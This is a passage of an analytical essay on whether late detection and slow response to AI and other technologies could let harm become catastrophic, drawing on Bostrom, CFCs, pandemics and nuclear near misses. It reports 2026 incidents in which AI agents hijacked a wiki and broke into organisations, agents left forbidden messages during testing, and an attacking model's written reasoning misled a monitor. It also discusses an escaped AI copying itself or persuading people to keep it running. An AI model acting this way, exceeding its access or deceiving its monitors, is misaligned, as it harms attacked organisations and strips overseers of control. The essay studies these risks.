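Some harms give no clear signal that a company should reverse an update. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues estimated a more than 10% chance that inequality and unemployment caused by AI would do what the study counted as catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic countermeasures. People already know that AI might take jobs, but they may learn too late how many it has taken, since wages and employment change for many other reasons. By then companies will have reorganised around AI, and switching off one model will not bring the old jobs back.

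Companies can also delay correction by keeping incidents to themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A company can have good reasons to delay publication, since a report might reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, but they do not justify a delay in telling the victim, who needs the information to fix it.

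When one developer doesn't disclose an incident, others also lack a reason to check their own systems. After OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, Anthropic took only a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had understood and published what its team saw in late May, Anthropic might have started looking almost two months earlier.

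## When late correction becomes catastrophe

A two-month delay in discovering an attack does little damage if the attacker needs years to do something irreversible, but it could be fatal if the attacker needs only weeks. Late correction leads to catastrophe only if

**harm time < detection time + response time.**

- *Harm time* runs from the first dangerous use of a technology to irreversible harm on the scale of a catastrophe.
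- *Detection time* runs from the first dangerous use until people who could act recognise the danger.
- *Response time* runs from that recognition until countermeasures work.

Britain took about a century after the first warning to ban asbestos, and many people died because of the delay. But asbestos could never have killed a large share of humanity, so its harm time was effectively infinite. Detection time can also be negative, because people sometimes recognise a danger before anyone creates it. The Manhattan Project's physicists worked out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere three years before they set one off.

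### CFCs, pandemics and escaped AI

Detecting the harm from CFCs took 44 years from their first sales around 1930, and the response in rich countries took another 22. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and their use kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Even a loss that large might not have been a catastrophe, and it would have come about 135 years after the first sales, so correction arrived with decades to spare.

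The world avoided worse ozone loss partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, pointed out in 1995 that industry might have based its coolants on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively. Crutzen thought using it would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. When industry chose chlorine, nobody knew how long the harm would take to appear.

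An engineered pandemic would leave much less time. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, a billion people are infected after about 70 days. If it doubles every week, it takes just over five months. Detection time is especially uncertain because an attacker could try to prolong it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, worried about a virus that combines long latency with high mortality. If people spread such a virus for 30 days before feeling ill, and cases doubled every three days, the 100 cases would become about 100,000 before the first patient saw a doctor. Nobody knows whether one virus could spread that fast, stay hidden that long and also kill most of the people it infects. Untreated HIV is slow to cause illness and usually fatal, but it spreads slowly.

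The response might also fail. Bostrom describes an Australian experiment in which researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Isolating people works sooner than developing a vaccine, and it lengthens harm time by slowing the spread.

Harm time is the most uncertain term for an AI system that escapes control. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself like a computer virus or persuade people to leave it running, so people could stop it only before it became that capable. The harm might therefore become irreversible before anyone was hurt. An escaped system would need money, computing power and perhaps human helpers. It might take weeks or decades to get enough of them, or it might never succeed. Rendall and colleagues report that experts also disagree about whether people would detect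 a misaligned system in time.

| Case | Harm time | Detection time | Response time | Most uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | More than a century | 44 years | 22 years | Harm time, when sales began |
| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps months | Days to many weeks | Weeks for isolation, about 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines | Detection time |
| Escaped AI | Unknown | 8 days to about 7 months for the main break-ins of 2026 | Hours on the developer's own servers, unknown for copies elsewhere | Harm time |

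The detection times of 2026 would be short enough if an escaped AI system needed ten years to become unstoppable, but several would be too long if it needed a month.

### How the arguments combine

Each of the three arguments concerns a different part of the inequality. Racing shortens harm time, because developers build stronger successors to a dangerous system before anyone has properly studied the original. It also weakens precautions, which makes dangerous use more likely. Institutional lag lengthens response time, and late discovery lengthens detection time.

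Several small effects can add up to a failure. Suppose that harm time is 24 months, detection takes 8 and the response takes 12, which leaves four months to spare. If racing takes three months off harm time, lag adds three to the response, and late discovery adds three to detection, any one of these changes alone would leave a month to spare, but any two would make the correction two months late.

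The three problems also cause one another. Companies in a race lobby against rules that would slow them down. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to promote secrecy, which delays detection and makes it harder for the public to debate the danger. Late detection gives legislators less evidence to act on.

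Counting the three arguments as independent support for the same conclusion would therefore be a mistake. Suppose someone gives each argument a 50% chance of being right. If the arguments were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one was right. If they are all right or all wrong depending on whether there is a race, the chance is only 50%.

Safeguards are more likely to fail together when their failures share a common cause. If a catastrophe requires careful developers, regulators and early detection all to fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 12.5% if the failures are independent, but 50% if a race makes them fail together. Slowing the race could therefore improve all three safeguards at once.

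### Why trial and error fails

Wildavsky's defence of trial and error assumes that people survive an error and can do better next time. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error fails for existential risks, because humanity would never recover from such a disaster, so nobody can wait for one to happen and then limit the damage and learn from it.

Experience with other disasters may be a poor guide too. People developed their attitudes to danger through repeated epidemics, wars, earthquakes and accidents, none of which ended humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom expects institutions based on this experience to be badly suited to existential risks, and people to find such risks hard to take seriously. Preventing an existential disaster also benefits everyone, including those who didn't help pay for it, so markets will probably provide too little prevention.

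In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom added that people may be confused about what a good future would be. He argued that humanity should therefore keep its ability to find out and change course, which an irreversible mistake would end.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) concludes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error", and institutions that prevent such a catastrophe from ever happening. If humanity faced 100 separate dangers of this kind, even a 99% chance of surviving each would leave only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

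The argument is strongest for extinction, because no one would survive to correct the mistake. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and they expect people could eventually recover from those. The survivors could learn from such a disaster, though only after terrible harm. People can also learn about a large failure from smaller ones with the same causes.

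Bostrom counts a danger as a risk if the best evidence at the time leaves some chance of disaster, so the first nuclear test qualifies even though physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. This definition makes sense because people have to decide with the knowledge they have. But almost any new experiment has some imaginable chance of disaster, so banning everything with a chance above zero would stop nearly all research. People who rely on foresight therefore also need to estimate how likely a danger is and what they would have to give up to avoid it.

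### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either inevitably or unless people take extraordinary measures to prevent it.

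Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade. He argues that the world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

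| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Why devastation follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction, and the means are easy to get |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike would leave the attacker safe | Powerful states gain by doing something devastating or risking it |
| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than in reality | Many people gain by each doing a little damage |
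| 0 | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | Nobody knows about the danger, and even people who cooperated fully would go ahead |

The racing argument describes a type 2a vulnerability, in which competitors accept a risk that falls on everyone. Late discovery is closest to type 0. Institutional lag is a background condition for all four types, because the world lacks effective prevention when the dangerous technology is invented.

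The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows that experts can miss a danger even when they have looked for it. Scientists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong rather than the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

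Bostrom also explains why governments might not be able to wait until a danger is obvious. Countries need time to agree that they need an arrangement, negotiate its terms and set up institutions, and a few holdouts can delay this for decades. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. With a new and easy weapon, the warning could be as short as hours or days. It could even be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious, if people deny it or if explaining it in public would teach others how to cause it.

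The hypothesis is hard to test because it refers to "some point", so it could be true even if the dangerous technology is centuries away and has nothing to do with AI. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis supports the claim that ordinary institutions could be too slow for some technologies, but deciding whether AI is one of them requires evidence about AI.

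The remedies could also be dangerous. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch whatever an AI system flags as suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world economy. He makes no overall judgment about such measures and acknowledges that they could help a despotic government stay in power. If such a government ruled the whole world and never fell, the remedy would itself have permanently disempowered humanity.

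### Catastrophe by accumulation

An AI catastrophe might build up from many smaller harms rather than begin with one escaped system or one weapon. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of risk *accumulative*. The harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with *decisive* risk, in which a single abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its future.

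Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has poisoned public debate, criminals hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

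The timing inequality fits this scenario badly because there is no single first dangerous use to measure time from. Comparing the rates of harm and repair works better. Suppose a society's ability to recover from shocks starts at 100, and each year new harms reduce it by 8 points while repairs restore 5. After 20 years it has fallen to 40. In this version, slow institutions are dangerous even if they eventually correct every individual harm, because new harms arrive faster than institutions can repair the old ones.

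Detection is also difficult because different agencies monitor elections, banks and power grids, and each may see only a manageable problem. Kasirzadeh therefore wants them to share data and look for combined effects, as financial regulators do with risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends more centralised control, like the international limits on nuclear weapons.

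One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 shows that a crisis can spread fast, but the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. Connections also let countries send one another food, medicine and expertise. The accumulative account makes it plausible that many small AI harms could do lasting damage, but there is much less support for the claim that they could cause a collapse with no recovery.

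### Technologies that caused no catastrophe

Railways, cars, electricity and industrial chemicals all had competing companies, slow regulators and harms that people recognised late. Someone who applied the three arguments to each might have wrongly predicted catastrophe every time.

One reply is that historians would find no human extinctions in the record however dangerous technology was, because an extinction would have left nobody to record it. This doesn't explain why they also record no technological disaster that killed a third of humanity, since such a disaster would have left plenty of historians. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our own survival, but it seems to be some evidence that the risk was low. Someone who has pulled the trigger of an unfamiliar gun 50 times and is still alive has good reason to think it is unloaded, even though a dead person could not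 have drawn that conclusion.

The record is also worse for some peoples than for humanity as a whole. Bostrom points out that the European inventions that made it possible to cross oceans and fight far from home were devastating for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

A good record is also weak evidence against rare disasters. If 300 powerful technologies have caused no global catastrophe, the chance per technology is probably below 1%. But if that chance were 0.5%, the next 200 technologies would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

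Nuclear near misses provide a stronger reply. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Scholars dispute how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cold War, and some think avoiding one took a good deal of luck. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, they would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since. At 5% a year, that chance would have been only 2%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but not against a risk of 1% a year.

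These near misses do not make railways or electricity any more dangerous. The objection succeeds against anyone who infers catastrophe from racing, lag and late discovery alone, but it is much weaker when people have separate reasons to think a technology could kill on that scale, as with nuclear weapons. For AI, the dispute is still over whether loss of control or misuse could be that destructive.

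### Small accidents as warnings

People may correct AI's faults after small accidents, long before a large one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research that draws on the nuclear industry for ways to do this. It describes proposals to report and investigate AI accidents and near misses, as nuclear operators and airlines do, and a proposal to make developers show that risks stay below a set level before they go ahead.

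Whether small accidents come first depends on how common they are compared with catastrophes. If they are 99 times as common, there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe comes before any warning, and if they are twice as common, the chance is 33%. In the break-ins of 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations and none did anything close to catastrophic damage, so a catastrophe with no earlier warning now looks less likely than it did when the danger was only theoretical. But these warnings came from agents that got caught, so they may be weak evidence about a system that is better at hiding.

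People can also get used to warnings. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had found damage to the seals of the shuttle's rocket boosters after several flights. The shuttles had landed safely, so managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, when testing continued after one team had seen agents leaving forbidden messages. Rendall and colleagues argue that decades without nuclear war have led people to act as if deterrence will work forever, and that apparent success in aligning AI could make people similarly complacent.

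Competition may limit how much a warning achieves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that smaller disasters are unlikely to slow a race unless they change what competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for damage. A company that thought its own AI was safer than its rival's might even speed up, because the warning would make the rival's victory seem more dangerous.

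The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic improved their monitoring and let outside evaluators in, and the White House Accord followed within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord left the rewards for being first largely unchanged. In response to the warnings, companies fixed particular faults faster than the pressure to race eased.

A worse accident might lead to stronger rules. Bostrom thinks the public would support extreme measures after several spectacular disasters. Without such clear evidence, he thinks, the will to prevent the next one may never appear. To be useful, a warning has to be bad enough to change people's minds, resemble the larger danger, and leave enough time to act. The accidents of 2026 show that AI can produce warnings, but they don't show that any warning will meet all three conditions.

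### AI as a defence

AI could also make detection and response faster. A monitoring system can read every action of thousands of agents, which no human team could do. AI could find and repair software weaknesses, spot unusual disease outbreaks and help design vaccines.

Bostrom recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. A temporary defence may be enough if a permanent one follows. But if attacking remains easier than defending even when both technologies are mature, a head start for defence only postpones the problem. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed into whether AI can be developed in ways that favour defenders.

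AI will help least where most of the time goes to things other than thinking. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days. To save months, it would have had to speed up trials, manufacturing or approval.

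Defensive AI can also share the faults of the systems it monitors. If both come from the same model, they may miss the same problems. An attacking model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did in one of the Claude incidents. A company could use different models as monitors and test them against simulated attacks. It would still need people with the authority to stop a profitable system after a warning, and a company in a race has more reason to ignore warnings.
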